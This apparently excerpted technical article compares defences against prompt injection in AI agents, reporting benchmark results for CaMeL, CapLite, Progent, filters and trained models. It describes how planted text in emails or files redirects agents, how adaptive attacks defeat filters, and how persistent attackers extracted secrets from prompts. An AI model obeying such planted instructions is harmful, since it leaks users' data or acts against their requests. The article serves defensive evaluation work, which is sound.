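With the dual LLM pattern, the harness can include the hosting company's full notice in its report to the user without the orchestrator ever reading it. Putting stored text in a message to someone else is riskier. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a reply drafted this way could contain hidden private data or new planted instructions for the recipient's own agent.

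### Can a small model write the plan?

A plan or program protects the user only if the model can write a good one. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested this directly with 15 downloadable models, 13 of them between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters and the other two with 32 and 35 billion. Each model filled every role in each defence. They used AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 929 attacks per model. These are the averages and totals for all 15:

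| Defence | What the model has to write | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks, of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing extra | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | A policy on which calls to allow | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A plan of linked tool calls | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A plan and a checklist of values | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
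| CaMeL | A program | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | A plan that code then checks | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

The small models wrote poor policies. Those written for Progent let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models, and they also blocked 25% to 77% of the changes that the agents tried to make under attack. The share of attacks that got past Progent rose from 3.0% with Qwen3 1.7B to 14.2% with Qwen3 32B, because the larger models followed planted text more readily and their policies didn't offset this. DRIFT stopped every attack on four models, but those models completed fewer than 10% of their tasks.

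CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but often because the model had not produced a working program to run. On 8 of the 15 models, more than 15% of attempts ended without one. Granite 4.2 8B failed to produce one in 68% of attempts. Within the Gemma 4 family, the larger model failed less often, with a failure rate of 3.3% for Gemma 4 12B compared with 22.9% for Gemma 4 E2B.

Xu and colleagues designed CapLite so that the model never decides what is allowed. The planner lists the actions before looking anything up and leaves blanks for the details it still needs. Code extracts possible values for each blank, and the model can only choose among them. Before any action that changes something, code checks that the recipient, amount or other target appears word for word in the user's request. Planted text therefore can't replace an address the user gave for Dana, but if the user writes only "tell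 the hosting company", CapLite has to ask for the address.

Both the fixed plan and the check on values mattered. In a test with eight of the models, 1,258 of 7,432 attacks succeeded without a defence, 106 with only the fixed plan, and 53 with the value check and a planner that could add actions after reading. CapLite doesn't restrict free text, so planted text could still change the body of an issue. It also doesn't prevent attacks that only try to put a sentence in the agent's final reply, and the attack counts leave these out.

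Four of the models are ones that NVIDIA recommends for home use. No attack succeeded on any of them under CaMeL or CapLite, but the cost in completed tasks was severe:

| Model | Tasks completed with no defence | With CaMeL | With CapLite | Successful attacks with no defence, of 929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 90.7% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 191 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 93.8% | 32.0% | 27.8% | 114 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 81.4% | 53.6% | 41.2% | 357 |
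| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 90.7% | 42.3% | 42.3% | 211 |

Qwen3.5 9B does very well on these tasks when it can react to each result, but fails about two-thirds of them when it must plan everything in advance. Across all 15 models, 43% of CapLite's failures came from a plan with missing or wrong actions. Another 8% came from questions to the user that nobody answered in the test, so a real user would see slightly better results. The models also ran without step-by-step reasoning, which might have improved their plans. I would treat the exact figures with some caution because CapLite's developers ran the comparison, using one benchmark and one run per model, but the set-up is unlikely to explain a loss this large.

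A person or a hosted model can write the plan, leaving only the reading to the small model. The backup check is the same every night, so its owner can write the program once or have a hosted model write it from the request alone. Willison quotes a similar suggestion from the CaMeL paper, in which a powerful hosted model plans and a smaller local one reads. The hosted model's provider then sees the request but none of the mail. This looks like the most promising arrangement for a home computer, but neither set of tests covers it, because Jacob and colleagues used hosted models and Xu and colleagues gave every role to the same model. The small model would still sometimes put a wrong value in the form.

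When requests change from day to day, the owner can either let a hosted model see each one or accept that a local planner will fail at more than half of them in most cases.

### Filters and training

Other defences leave the agent's design unchanged and try to stop the model from acting on planted text. One is a filter, a separate classifier that checks each email or file before the agent reads it. Another is to train the agent's own model to disregard instructions in emails and files. Both let the agent react freely to what it finds, so it usually completes more tasks than it would with a fixed plan.

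How well they last depends on the attacker. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones, in which a program sees how the agent responds and revises the planted text. These are their results for Qwen3 4B:

| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
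|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text | 29.1% | 28.3% | 57.7% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| MetaSecAlign, a training method | 3.5% | 12.5% | 64.9% |
| RETA, their own training method | 2.9% | 2.9% | 60.8% |

The adaptive attacks used only 40 cases, chosen because the model was vulnerable to them, so the two attack columns aren't directly comparable. PIGuard did no better against the adaptive attacks than having no defence, although its results against fixed attacks were excellent. RETA held up better against them. It trains the model to check whether its next action follows from the user's request, which stays the same however the attacker words the planted text. The most successful adaptive attack against RETA worked in 3 of the 40 cases (7.5%), but its developers chose the attacks, so it still needs independent testing.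 *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes how attackers who adapt have defeated many published defences of this kind.

Instructions in the prompt are the easiest defence to try. Nguyen and colleagues found that stronger instructions reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a subset of attacks that had succeeded unusually often, though some models then completed fewer tasks. With safety classifiers, about 44% of the attacks still succeeded. These attacks were also fixed.

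*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) shows that such instructions can fail against a persistent attacker. The researchers hid secrets in the prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro and had another model try to extract them, with ten attempts per round. Every defence that relied on a model broke within 300 rounds. A fixed rule in code, which blocked any reply containing text from the prompt, leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts. The test partly guaranteed that result, because it counted a leak only if the reply contained the secret or other prompt text as written. A secret spelled backwards would have got past the rule without being counted. The attacker was also the user, not the sender of an email, and the company behind the study sells this kind of testing.

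A filter in front of the reader can still be worth adding, because blocking some of the planted text means fewer false values end up in the form. But it needs testing on the owner's ordinary mail first. When Xu and colleagues added AgentDojo's own attack detector to eight models, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 47.2% to 26.7%, presumably because the detector flagged harmless text, and 3% of attacks still succeeded. In the backup job, a false alarm could remove the genuine maintenance notice before it reached the reader, and the user would be told that the hosting company hadn't written.
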